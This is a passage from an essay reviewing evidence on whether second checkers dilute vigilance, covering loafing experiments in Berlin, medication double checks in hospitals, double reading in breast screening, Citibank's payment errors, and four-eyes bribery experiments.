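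To verify a diagnosis, participants had to click two buttons and read the underlying data. A participant who did nothing for five seconds lost the chance to check that chamber, and each click added three seconds. Careful checking therefore took time away from the other two jobs. The researchers told participants in one group that each was solely responsible for everything. They told those in the other group that the person at the next desk, behind a partition, was checking the same chambers, and that only the team's result would count.

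Over 48 minutes, each participant saw 144 diagnoses. Those working alone verified 112 on average, and those with a partner verified 85, about a quarter fewer. The gap grew during the session, as people working alone checked slightly more over time and people with partners checked slightly less. The two groups reported similar motivation, so a manager who asked checkers how motivated they were would probably not have noticed the difference.

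Between them, the two members of a pair verified 125 of the 144 diagnoses (87%), compared with 112 (78%) for a person alone. The difference was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a second person. That conclusion is too strong for their data. If both partners had checked as much as people did alone, and independently of each other, they would have covered about 95%, so loafing seems to have removed about half of the possible gain. With 36 participants there can have been only about nine pairs, which is too few to show whether the remaining half was real or due to chance. The automation also never failed, so the researchers measured how often people checked, not how many faults they caught.

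*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two further experiments in which the automation did fail. Some participants worked alone, some had a partner and expected only a team evaluation, and some had a partner but expected individual feedback. Those who expected only a team evaluation made significantly fewer checks than those working alone and found 25% fewer failures. Even the combined result of two partners was no better than one person's.

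A loss of this size would not normally cancel the benefit of a second checker. If each partner finds a quarter fewer faults than a lone checker, and their misses are independent, the pair does worse than one person only when the lone checker finds more than about 89% of the faults. If a lone checker finds half the faults, the pair finds 61%. So either the people working alone found nearly all the failures, or partners tended to miss the same ones, or there were too few pairs to detect a modest gain. Partners could easily miss the same failures if both skipped checks whenever the other jobs became demanding.

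Participants who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, and their pairs did better than one person. This is the strongest evidence in the Berlin programme that people were relying on their partners. Fatigue, boredom and the demands of the other jobs should have affected both groups with partners equally, since the groups differed only in whether people expected individual feedback.

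### One inspector after another

In a sequential check, either inspector may rely on the other. Marija Bertovic tested both possibilities in her dissertation, *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (2015; summarised in Cymek, 2024), using a simulation in which participants searched ultrasonic images of a copper component for cracks and pores. In one study, people who believed a second inspection would follow found as many flaws as people who worked alone. In another, Bertovic told some second inspectors that their predecessor was highly experienced and told others only that they had a predecessor. The first inspector had in fact found just 66% of the flaws, and both groups could see this. They performed equally well, which suggests that a colleague's visible mistakes matter more than their reputation.

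Conte and Jacobs (1997) found loafing when participants looked for errors in a document that a highly reliable reviewer had already checked. These participants spent less time and missed more errors, but this did not happen when the first reviewer was less reliable.

Cymek and Manzey (2022) used the simulated chemical plant again, with quality control as one of three simultaneous jobs. In one experiment, the second inspector could not see the first inspector's decisions. This is called a blinded check, and it is independent in the sense used earlier. Neither inspector loafed. In the other experiment, the second inspector saw the decisions of a partner who was almost always right. The first inspectors again worked as hard as people working alone, but the second inspectors checked less and less and missed more defects than people working alone. They did not put the effort they saved into the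 job that only they were responsible for. In both experiments, pairs still found more defects than individuals did.

Cymek (2024) repeated the comparison with a task closer to breast screening and no other tasks to distract participants. They looked for the letter E in noisy images that mimicked mammograms, while ignoring the similar letter F. Participants sharpened parts of each blurred image by moving a small tool over it with the mouse, which let the computer record how much of the image they examined and for how long. Four images appeared at a time, and the frame around them turned yellow after 24 seconds and pink after 36 to encourage participants to hurry. Of the 320 images, 32 contained a target.

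Some participants believed that they were the first or second inspector in a pair. They logged in together with a supposed partner, and second inspectors waited about eight minutes for the first folder of images. The computers were not connected, and Cymek combined the results of first and second inspectors afterwards to see what each pair would have found.

The first experiment, with 60 participants, used blinded checks. The second, with 57, showed second inspectors invented marks from a supposed partner. The marks identified every target in the first three quarters of the session but none in the last, as if a reliable colleague had become tired. The comparison of detection rates in this experiment therefore covers only the last quarter.

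| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded: targets found | 40% | 50% | 46% | 71% |
| Not blinded: targets found in the last quarter | 36% | 44% | 34% | 67% |
| Not blinded: seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Not blinded: false alarms per session | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

When the checks were blinded, inspectors in pairs searched as long and as widely as people working alone, and the differences between the three individual groups were small enough to be due to chance. Two people who each independently found 40% of the targets would together find about 64%. The pairs found 71%, so Cymek saw no sign of dilution.

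When second inspectors could see their partner's marks, they spent about a fifth less time on each image than first inspectors did. They spent only slightly less time than people working alone, and that difference was not significant. First inspectors seemed to try harder than people working alone, perhaps because they knew a partner would see their marks, and this accounted for part of the gap between the two inspectors. Pairs had almost the same detection rate as in the blinded experiment.

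Second inspectors who saw the marks also raised far fewer false alarms than anyone else. They may have been more careful about what they marked, or they may have assumed that a good colleague had already dismissed any unmarked spot. That assumption would be a form of reliance, and in a real screening programme it could lead a radiologist to dismiss a correct suspicion.

The last quarter is a poor test of complacency because the marks disappeared suddenly. Second inspectors examined slightly more of each image in that quarter, probably because they noticed that their partner had stopped finding anything. A real colleague who gets tired is more likely to miss a few targets than all of them, which would give the next inspector less reason to be suspicious.

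The results for first inspectors are more consistent. In five experiments (one by Bertovic, two by Cymek and Manzey, and two by Cymek), researchers told first inspectors that someone else would check after them, and did not find that they worked less hard or detected less. Since first inspectors have no earlier result to influence them, these experiments are the most direct test of whether people relax because another check exists. The results count against the idea that people routinely get careless because someone will check their work later. But they rule out only a large loss, since Cymek's experiments had enough participants to detect large differences and could easily have missed a drop of 5% or 10%.

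It is unclear why people loafed when they monitored a machine together but not when they made blinded checks one after the other. Cymek (2024) suggests that a heavy workload encourages people to leave work to a partner, which may explain why second inspectors who saw their partner's decisions slackened more in the chemical plant than in the image search. Workload can't be the whole explanation, because Cymek and Manzey's blinded inspectors also had other jobs and did not loaf. Two people may also be more likely to think that one of them is unnecessary when they watch the same display at the same time. To test this, researchers would have to give people the same task in parallel and in sequence.

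### Inspecting boards after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked whether people would also rely on a machine that had checked before them. The 42 students in the analysis searched images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults, using a sharpening tool like the one in the letter search. One group worked alone, while the other received boards that a robot arm called Panda had supposedly inspected, with its findings marked in red.

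Participants saw the arm move a camera over a tray of boards and could hear it working behind a partition during the experiment. The marks came from a script, not from any inspection by the arm. The script marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session and missed five of the 24 in the last quarter.

People working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, while people working after the robot found 3.3. The two groups spent about the same time on each board, examined about the same area and rated their own effort similarly. The researchers suggest that people who worked with the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, managers who monitor how long a check takes could miss the problem. But the evidence is fairly thin. The difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold on what appears to be a one-sided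 test, which counts only a difference in the direction the researchers predicted. It would probably have fallen just short on a two-sided test.

Some of the loss may also have occurred because there was little to find, whether or not people thought about the robot. The people working alone had 96 defects to find during the session, while those working after the robot had nothing left to find for three quarters of it, because the robot had marked everything. Searchers miss more targets when targets are rare, even when they work alone. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Separating the two causes would require a third group who worked alone on boards with very few defects.

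The same problem affects every experiment in which the second inspector sees the marks of a very reliable predecessor. It matters in practice because the two causes have different remedies. Individual feedback should help a checker who relies on a colleague, but one who has stopped expecting to find faults may need to see more of them, for example if a manager plants some.

Even with this loss, a robot and a human together found far more defects than a human alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, and the human inspectors added about three more, for a total of roughly 94. People working alone found about 80%, or 77. If the people in the robot group had been as attentive as those working alone, the total would have been about 95, so their inattention led to about one more missed defect. These results depend on how accurate the researchers made their imaginary robot. A less accurate robot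 would leave more defects for people to miss, though they would also see more of its mistakes and might trust it less.

### Short sessions, students and artificial faults

The Berlin participants were mostly students or other young adults with little or no experience of the task, and they worked for between 48 and about 90 minutes. Nobody was harmed if they missed a letter E or a cracked capacitor. A nurse has more reason to be careful than a paid volunteer, because a mistake could harm a patient or lead to the loss of a professional licence. Faults were also much more common than in real life. One in ten of the simulated mammograms contained a target, whereas radiologists find three to five cancers in every 1,000 screening cases. Real inspectors therefore have more reason to expect no fault, whether or not a colleague is also checking.

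Partners in the experiments were also strangers, or did not exist. Colleagues who have worked together for years know much more about each other's reliability, but it is hard to say how this would change the results. Someone who has never seen a colleague make a mistake may rely on them more than any participant in Berlin relied on a stranger, while someone who has seen several mistakes may compensate by checking more carefully.

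People in a laboratory, like guards in a security exercise, know they are being tested and are probably more careful than usual. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch try to limit this effect by keeping the experimenter out of sight and tracking the mouse instead of people's eyes, but they accept that loafing may be weaker in a laboratory than at work. In Brewer Gillham's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* (2023), Cymek calls for tests in real workplaces with skilled workers who routinely work alongside robots. Onnasch says in the same article that the loss of motivation tends to be much greater in longer shifts with routine tasks and little feedback.

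The Berlin data give mixed support for the claim about longer shifts. In the 2016 experiment, people with partners checked less as the session went on while people alone checked more, and a longer session might have widened the gap. But in the 2024 experiment with visible marks, the second inspectors kept a fairly steady pace while people working alone sped up.

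## Double checks in hospitals

Hospitals provide the workplace evidence that the Berlin experiments lacked, because medication errors, unlike attacks on nuclear plants, are common enough to count. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) cites an estimate of 237 million medication errors a year in England. Most do no harm, and more than half are made while giving the medicine to the patient.

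### The written rule and the ward

Halligan and colleagues obtained the medicines policies of 82 English hospital trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals. All of them required two people to check at least some controlled drugs, such as morphine, which also makes the drugs harder to steal. Just over three-quarters required a double check for children's medicines, for drugs given into a vein and for doses that need a complex calculation, though few defined "complex". The rules for insulin varied most. Some trusts required a second practitioner to check every form of it, while others let patients be the second checker for their own injections. Halligan and colleagues suspect that hospitals add a drug to their double-check lists after a local error with it, so that the lists reflect past errors more than research.

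Most of the 82 policies instructed both nurses to confirm some or all of the "five rights" (right patient, medicine, dose, time and route). Although 63% of the policies called for an independent check, only 26% explained how to do one or why independence matters. One of the clearer policies instructed the second person to work out a calculation separately before confirming a colleague's answer.

The researchers also surveyed the officers responsible for medication safety at these hospitals, and 48 replied. Only 4% thought that checks always followed the policy, and the most common answer was "some of the time". One officer believed that nurses often ask "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask "what is this?"

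*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes how nurses double-checked medicines on three English children's wards. Most medicines there required an independent second check, but a researcher who spent 230 hours on the wards saw nurses complete very few. One nurse described the usual exchange as "that's paracetamol, I want 3ml and the other person just says, yes or no". The hospitals required two registered nurses to sign for a dose, and telling the second nurse what to confirm was the quickest way to get that signature. Nurses had too little time and too few colleagues to do more, and some thought a full check was pointless when they knew the drug and the child.

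They also found the rules arbitrary. One nurse said she could give a salbutamol inhaler on her own, but needed a second checker if she attached a yellow spacer, the tube that helps a child breathe in the drug. A nurse responsible for medication safety had asked the children's service to drop the rule for oral medicines, since no law required it, but the service refused. One hospital had installed barcode scanners to enforce the checks, but nurses overrode them and signed by hand when wristband printers broke down or spilled medicine made labels unreadable.

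Better instructions may not be enough to make nurses check independently. In 2016, Westbrook and colleagues observed a Sydney children's hospital where nurses did nearly all the required double checks but almost none independently, even though the hospital had a detailed policy with a flow chart of each nurse's role.

### Whether a second nurse reduces errors

The classic ward trial assigned nurses to give medicines with either one or two people checking. Patients received 2.98 wrong doses per 1,000 with a single check and 2.12 with a double check, a statistically significant difference. Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018), in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, note that the researchers who ran the trial doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically.

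The second check prevented about 29% of errors, or roughly one error per 1,160 doses. If each check took 6.4 minutes, the average in Sydney, nurses would spend about 124 hours on second checks for every error they prevented. That could be worthwhile for a chemotherapy drug but not for a vitamin. A careful second checker should also prevent much more than 29% of errors. One who caught half would have reduced the rate to about 1.5 errors per 1,000 doses.

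Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, tested emergency and intensive care nurses in a simulation. They randomly assigned 43 pairs to single or double checking and planted two errors, a wrong vial and a wrong dose for the patient's weight. Double checking helped with both, according to PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, but it helped more with the vial, which was easier to spot. Westbrook and colleagues report that seven of the 21 pairs told to double-check identified the planted errors, compared with two of the 22 told to single-check. With so few pairs, this difference could be due to chance, and most pairs in both groups missed at least one error.

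Some of the double checks in this trial did harm. When the first nurse voiced a concern, the second sometimes offered false reassurance or hurried the first along, which could not happen to a nurse working alone. Four of the 22 pairs told to single-check asked for a second opinion anyway, which probably made the difference between the groups look smaller than it was.

The Sydney study is much larger and took place on real wards, but Westbrook and colleagues did not assign nurses to double-check. Observers watched nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know how each dose had been checked then compared the observations with the children's records. Where the policy required a double check, there were 72 errors per 100 doses with one and 71 without. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and wards, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double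 check, but the data were consistent with anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. Errors were also no less serious with a double check.

These rates are hundreds of times higher than those in the older trial, mainly because the observers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except early or late doses. Many of these errors were minor. The comparison group was only 231 doses, for which nurses skipped or cut short the required check, possibly because the doses seemed easy. The study is therefore good evidence that primed checks do not bring a large benefit, but weaker evidence that they bring none.

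Nurses made fewer errors when they chose to double-check. The policy left the decision to them for 1,577 doses, and they asked a colleague to check 416. There were 29 errors per 100 doses when they asked and 37 when they did not, and most of the difference was in dose errors. Nearly all of these checks were primed too, so priming does not make every second check worthless. A nurse who asks for help because she is unsure may get more attention from her colleague than one who needs a signature. But nurses who ask for help may also be more careful, and the analysis could adjust only for recorded differences, such as experience and whether the nurse was doing something else at the time.

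Two reviews found too little evidence to settle whether double checking reduces medication errors. *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) covered 16 articles, of which only three were quantitative and only one was a randomised trial on real wards. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) included 13 studies and rated three as good quality. Of those three, one linked double checking with fewer errors, one found no association, and one measured only how often nurses followed the rule.

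PSQH disputes this count and says that both of the good studies that measured effectiveness favoured double checking. One was the Douglass simulation, and the other was an observational study in Finland, in which the odds of an error were less than half as high with a double check. The disagreement may be about how to treat a large difference in a small sample, which some reviewers would report as positive and others as not significant. Under either interpretation, the studies don't show that the checks used on most wards work.

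ISMP recommends that hospitals keep independent double checks for selected high-risk drugs and patients and make sure that staff do them properly. The studies listed in its guidance show that the procedure strongly affects how many errors are caught. In one, second checkers caught 95% of errors regardless of workload or time on shift. In another, second nurses working from a checklist found only 15% of wrong-patient errors, but found 80% when the checklist also told them to verify the patient's identity. Those nurses had a colleague to rely on in both cases, so the improvement came from the added instruction.

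Many hospitals instead try to get nurses to follow the existing rule more often. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, reviewed 14 studies, only four of which tested ways to improve adherence. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems that record each check all seemed to help, but the evaluations were limited and inconsistent. Studies of adherence often count signatures without assessing how the nurses checked. The Sydney hospital scored very well by that measure, but its double checks had no detectable benefit. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to redesign the work so that nurses can make independent checks, and to require them only where the risk is high.

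Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, cites an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 4,417 children, errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase. A cancer centre in Singapore also recorded no increase in errors after it made double checks optional. However, it relied on staff to report errors, and they reported fewer than ten a year before and after the change, so a real increase could have gone unnoticed.

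Reported errors are a poor guide even in larger samples. Massenzi, Parladori and colleagues (2026), in *Medical error in neonatal units*, surveyed 89 Italian units for newborn babies. Units where a second nurse checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting five or more errors a year as units that double-checked every drug. This does not clearly support checking everything, because units that did no double checks did not report significantly more errors than those that checked everything, and units with anonymous or electronic reporting reported more errors than the rest. The units that reported the most may have been the most willing to admit mistakes.

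A better answer may come from a five-year research programme in England, which began in January 2025 and is developing a way for one nurse to check medicines safely. Halligan (2025) says the programme aims to find out whether fewer double checks would save money without harming more patients.

### Reliance, priming or a check that never happened

Some double checks fail because the nurses never check the part that is wrong. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, observers recorded each step, including 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check. All 29 reached the patient. In 14 cases the nurses checked the incorrect step together and missed the mistake, and in the other 15 they apparently never checked that step.

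Omitted steps were even more common in a training exercise at Lausanne University Hospital, which requires an independent double check for opioids. In Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues (2025), *Opioid Room of Horrors*, 86 pairs of staff prepared morphine for a mannequin in a room with four planted errors. Between 55% and 63% of pairs found each error. The assessors also scored the double check on seven points, such as confirming the patient's identity and looking at the original prescription, and the typical pair completed only one. Fewer than half checked the dose, and only 9% checked the route. The exercise had no single-check group, so it cannot show whether the pairs would have done better separately. Still, hospitals should probably find out whether staff are doing the steps before assessing how carefully they do them.

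Schwappach and colleagues surveyed 274 cancer nurses in three Swiss hospitals, and 15% agreed that they sometimes relied too much on the second person in a double check, while 30% thought that some of their colleagues did. The true share may be higher than 15%, since people may not notice their own reliance or want to admit it. But two-thirds of the nurses said they were particularly vigilant when a drug required a double check, because they took the requirement as a sign that the drug was dangerous. A double check might therefore make some nurses more careful, especially if hospitals reserve it for a few drugs, since nurses can't tell which drugs are dangerous from a rule that applies to all of them.

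Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026) came closest to separating reliance from priming in *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, an experiment with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In each of 41 two-hour simulations, two nurses gave sets of medicines with planted errors, sometimes with a single check and sometimes with an independent double check, in random order. The nurses had 640 chances to detect an error in total.

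The last column of the table is calculated from the single-check rates. It shows what two nurses would find together if each were as careful as a nurse checking alone and they missed errors independently.

| Nurses' clinical experience | Single check | Independent double check | Two checks with no loss of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66% | 78% | 89% |
| Under five years | 73% | 67% | 93% |
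| Five years or more | 63% | 83% | 86% |

Overall, the second check produced about half the gain predicted by the multiplication, much like the pairs in the first Berlin comparison. Experienced nurses got nearly all of it, while less experienced nurses got none. The less experienced nurses' detection rate may have fallen, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

To measure loafing, the researchers compared nurses checking alone with the same nurses acting as the first checker of a pair, whom priming cannot affect. Less experienced nurses had a 26% higher detection rate when they checked alone, so if they found 73% of errors alone, they found roughly 58% as first checkers. In a 2021 article, the Children's Hospital Association had argued from the theory of social loafing that a first nurse is more likely to make an error when a second is there. The comparison is the best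 evidence so far that this can happen, at least with errors that a nurse ought to notice.

The first checker's lapses account for only part of the shortfall. If second checkers had independently found 58% of the errors too, the pairs would have caught about 82%. They caught 67%, so the second check added only about nine percentage points, or a fifth of what the first had missed. This rough calculation treats both members of a pair as equally experienced. Second checkers may have relied on their colleagues even more heavily than first checkers did. Some errors may have been too hard for any junior nurse to spot, or the second nurse may have noticed something and kept quiet. Pfeiffer and colleagues list such silence as a weakness of double checks, since people may not dare to correct a colleague of higher standing.

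The result for first checkers conflicts with the five Berlin experiments, in which first inspectors never did detectably worse than people working alone. The tasks differed, and the nurses worked beside a real colleague. A junior nurse may trust a colleague she can see, or may find it harder to concentrate while being watched. Detection rates cannot separate these explanations, because they measure how many errors a nurse found, not how hard she tried. The comparison by experience was a secondary analysis, so another trial would need to repeat it before a hospital wrote different rules for junior and senior staff.

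Westbrook describes the result more starkly in her article on the same trial, writing that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors in pairs than alone. This figure appears to describe how often each nurse detected errors individually, because the pairs together found more errors than single nurses. She is campaigning to end mandatory double checks, and her strongest argument is practical. Independent checks took about five minutes longer per set of medicines, and the nurses overwhelmingly told the researchers that they could not do these checks on a busy ward.

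On ordinary wards, priming and omitted steps are probably bigger problems than reliance. Independent checks raised detection by 11 percentage points in the simulation even with some loafing, while the primed checks in Sydney brought no clear benefit. The comparison is crude because nurses in the simulation knew that researchers were watching, while the Sydney results cover 22 weeks of ordinary work with the usual interruptions. No simulation has measured the effect of the interruptions that checks themselves cause. A nurse has to interrupt a colleague to get a check, and a third of the Swiss nurses said that being called to one often distracted them from their own work. To compare the causes properly, researchers would have to randomly assign nurses to primed, independent and single checks on the same wards.

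### Doctors who check one another

Second opinions among doctors have done better. AJMC's *Physician Crosschecking Reduces Adverse Events in Emergency Departments* reports a trial with 1,680 patients in six emergency departments, each of which used systematic cross-checking between doctors in one period and its usual practice in another. Adverse events were 40% less frequent with cross-checking. Emergency patients often see only one doctor, so a second could add a fresh judgement about the diagnosis or treatment, while a nurse who confirms that a label says paracetamol can add much less. Reviewing a case is also harder than checking a label, and people loaf less on hard tasks.

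Breast screening is the best-known example of a second check designed to be independent. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and a third reader or a panel settles disagreements. The Berlin experiments with simulated mammograms gave some reason to hide the first reader's marks from the second.

When two radiologists disagree about a mammogram, a third decides, mainly to limit false alarms. Two nurses who disagree about a syringe can easily stop and look again, but a woman recalled after a mammogram faces more tests and days of worry. Suppose that five women in 1,000 have cancer, and that each radiologist finds 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 4% of healthy women. One reader would find four cancers and recall about 40 healthy women. If two readers worked independently and either could trigger a recall, they would find 4.8 cancers but recall about 78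 healthy women. With a third independent reader deciding the disagreements, the programme would find about 4.5 cancers and recall only about five healthy women. Real programmes cannot do as well, because the same harmless shadow may fool all three readers. The example still shows that the main benefit of extra readers may be fewer needless recalls, which a study of missed cancers alone would not reveal.

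The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over part of this work. Software scored each mammogram for risk, and one radiologist read those with low scores while two read those with high scores. The control group had the usual two readings. Radiologists supported by the software found more cancers at screening with far fewer readings, and women in the AI group were no more likely to be diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds.

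This does not mean that the second radiologist had been useless, because the software in effect became another reader and directed radiologists' attention to the mammograms most likely to contain a cancer. Seeing its results also primed the radiologists, apparently without the harm that priming seems to do on a ward. One reason may be that a radiologist can use a risk score to decide how closely to look, whereas a nurse who hears "that's paracetamol, I want 3ml" already expects to see a particular drug and dose. The trial compared two whole systems, so it cannot show whether radiologists who read alone were more careful because no colleague would check the mammogram after them.

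## Two signatures in banks and two firms in audits

Hospitals use second checks mainly to catch honest mistakes. Banks also need them to prevent fraud, because a clerk may mistype an amount or deliberately send money to a friend.

The four-eyes principle requires at least two people to approve an action. Segregation of duties splits a task so that no one person can both carry it out and approve it. Delaware Banker's *Accounting for Success* (2025), an accounting firm's article for lenders, gives the standard example: whoever approves a bill should not also write the cheque and reconcile the bank account. Nobody in this example repeats a colleague's work, so segregation of duties need not involve a redundant check. It makes theft harder because a thief needs an accomplice and the person who reconciles the account may notice a payment that nobody approved.

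Multiplying probabilities can overstate how well two signatures prevent fraud. If one employee in 50 would go along with a dishonest payment, and two employees decided independently, both would agree only once in 2,500 times. But unlike someone who mistypes an amount, a thief may well look for a dishonest colleague to approve the payment. If the thief can choose who signs, the bank is protected only if none of the available colleagues is willing. The two employees can also talk, and one may persuade the other.

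Lambsdorff (2015), in *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust*, therefore considers a second signature worth its cost for large bank transfers, where an accidental error could be very expensive, but not as a defence against corruption. The evidence that a second signature catches mistakes is weaker than he implies, and so is the evidence that it fails to prevent corruption.

### Three approvals and $894 million

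In August 2020 Citibank was the administrative agent for a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, so it collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. Most of the loan was not due for another three years. Citibank had to send out $7.8 million in interest as part of a deal to restructure the debt (Dickinson Law, *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly*, 2022). Instead it sent about $894 million of its own money, which repaid the outstanding principal in full (midpage case summary, 2022).

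The loan software, Flexcube, could not easily pay only the interest. Staff had to enter the transaction as though Revlon were paying off the whole loan, then direct the principal to an internal Citibank "wash account" to keep it in the bank. The trial judge, Jesse Furman, described in his opinion how this went wrong. Citibank required three people to handle a payment of this size, an arrangement it called "six eyes": a maker entered the transaction, a checker reviewed it and an approver authorised it. The maker and the checker worked in India for a contractor, Wipro, and the approver was a Citibank manager in the United States.

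To keep the principal inside the bank, the maker had to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund". He filled in only the first. The checker reviewed and passed the entry. The approver, who had an email from the maker explaining the transaction, replied that it looked good and that the principal was going to the wash account. All three employees believed that the "principal" field was enough, although the bank's instructions required all three fields. The software then displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but did not give the amount. The staff expected $7.8 million to leave, so they had no reason to stop.

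This looks more like a common-mode failure than diluted vigilance. Each man knew which field held the wash account and thought the entry was right. Before authorising the payment, the approver had also read where the principal was supposed to go, which primed his check.

Reliance may still have played some part, since none of the three consulted the instructions and someone solely responsible for a transaction of this size might have. But people look things up when they are unsure, and these three were not. Making one of them solely responsible would probably have helped only if it had made him doubt what he thought he knew.

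The approver could have found the error without understanding the fields by comparing the total about to leave the bank with the intended interest payment of $7.8 million. Checking the settings required the same knowledge that the maker lacked.

Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned a total of about $385 million, but others kept roughly $500 million. A federal judge ruled in 2021 that they could keep it, but an appeals court overturned his decision in 2022.

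### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A payments employee missed the error, and so did a second official assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next day, according to Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment was posted. The bank reversed the entry several hours later.

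The two people who missed this error are more likely than the three in the Revlon case to have relied on a colleague's check. The Revlon entry looked correct to anyone who misunderstood the software, but nobody could believe that $81 trillion was the right amount. At least one of the two probably never compared the amount with the instruction, though either trust in a colleague or habit could explain that. The backup screen could also have contributed. It was rarely used, and its amount field came filled with zeros that the payments employee had to delete.

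The first two employees looked at the transaction itself, while the third caught the error by looking at its effect on the balances, where a confusing input screen could not hide the mistake. Banks call a check that finds errors after they happen a detective control. Citi told the Financial Times that its detective controls had promptly identified the error and would also have stopped any money leaving the bank (*Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*, 2025).

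A check that finds errors after a transfer is much less useful once the money has left the bank. Both errors came to light within about a day, but the $81 trillion had only moved between two of Citi's own ledger accounts. In the Revlon case, the lenders already had the money, and some of them refused to return it. A bank can therefore accept a weak second signature on a transfer it can reverse, as long as someone examines the balances soon afterwards. A payment to outsiders needs the better check before the money leaves.

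According to an internal report seen by the Financial Times, Citi had ten near misses of $1 billion or more that year and 13 the year before, meaning cases in which the bank processed the wrong amount but recovered the money. These figures include only errors that got past the people who approved them. Without a count of the errors those people stopped, we can't calculate their detection rate, let alone how much it would change if each approver worked alone.

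### Bribing two officials instead of one

Many anti-corruption bodies recommend the four-eyes principle because they assume two people are harder to bribe than one. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, found no theory or data to support this assumption and tested it with 192 participants at the University of Munich.

One participant played a client, who could offer an official a bribe of up to 12 units of money. The experimenter tripled the bribe, on the reasoning that money is worth more to a poorly paid official than to a rich firm. The official could refuse, in which case most of the money went to "the public", or accept. An official who accepted could then do the client a favour in return or keep the money without doing so. The favour cost the official 4 units, gained the client 16 and cost the public 24, so it did more harm than good. "The public" meant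 either other participants or a donation to Doctors without Borders. The instructions never mentioned corruption, and the same people played together for ten rounds.

In some sessions one official decided alone, and in others two decided together. The two first chose separately. If they disagreed, each learned the other's choice and both chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute, and if they could not agree after that, the honest option took effect. Either official could therefore block a corrupt deal by sticking with the honest option.

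Schikora tested pairs of officials in two versions. In one, each official received as much as a lone official would from the same bribe, so any difference from lone officials came only from deciding together. In the other, the two shared the bribe and the cost of the favour, which is closer to what would happen if a rule added a second official and the client paid no more.

| | One official | Two officials, each paid in full | Two officials sharing the bribe |
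|---|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered (units) | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Corrupt deals completed | 25% | 47% | 42% |
| Deals on which the two first disagreed | – | 32% | 39% |
| Share of those disagreements that ended in a corrupt deal | – | 73% | 53% |
| Deals completed because both officials favoured them at once | – | 24% | 22% |

If two officials each had a 25% chance of going along with a deal and decided independently, about 6% of deals would have gone through. The pairs completed seven or eight times as many. Sharing the bribe reduced corruption slightly, and clients responded by offering more.

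The last row of the table helps to explain the increase. Pairs in which both officials wanted the corrupt deal from the start completed about as many deals as lone officials did. If every dissenting official had used the veto, adding a second person would have made almost no difference. Corruption rose because most dissenters gave way. (Even the officials' first choices were far from independent. They were responding to the same bribe, and after a few rounds they knew each other's views.)

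Schikora also read the messages. Of 132 statements, 39% were arguments for returning the favour so that the bribes would continue, and another 8% were proposals to refuse a favour once to get a larger bribe next time. Only 12% mentioned the harm to others. In more than three-quarters of the conversations where somebody raised that harm, somebody then argued for keeping the client happy. Pairs were also more selective than lone officials, returning fewer favours for small bribes and more for large ones. Schikora concludes that two people are better than one at working out a profitable strategy, which in this game meant trading favours for bribes.

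Lambsdorff also suggests that officials who work in pairs may become loyal enough to overlook each other's offences, and that each may feel that taking money is acceptable as long as the other does not object. The second explanation is a form of diffusion of responsibility. An experiment in *Essays on corruption and responsibility*, a University of Nottingham thesis, gives it some support. People were more willing to take part in bribery, where two people share responsibility, than in embezzlement. In Schikora's messages, though, the officials mostly discussed how to earn more and showed little sign of looking for an excuse.

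*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared groups with individuals among 504 students in Germany and China. Groups were more corrupt than individuals in both countries, whether offering or taking bribes. The only exception was German women, who were less corrupt in groups than alone. In Germany, all-male groups were the most corrupt, while in China mixed groups were more corrupt than single-sex groups. Differences between so many subgroups can arise by chance, so these results don't justify choosing bank signatories by sex.

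Not every experiment had the same result. In one bribery game, two people on the briber's side had to agree before a bribe could be paid. The rule made no difference when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Results may differ across experiments because officials who can talk to each other can talk each other into a corrupt deal. Horten (2018) tested this in a student project at the University of Passau, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, and found that communication had no significant effect on the people taking bribes. The project may have been too small to detect an effect, so the explanation remains open.

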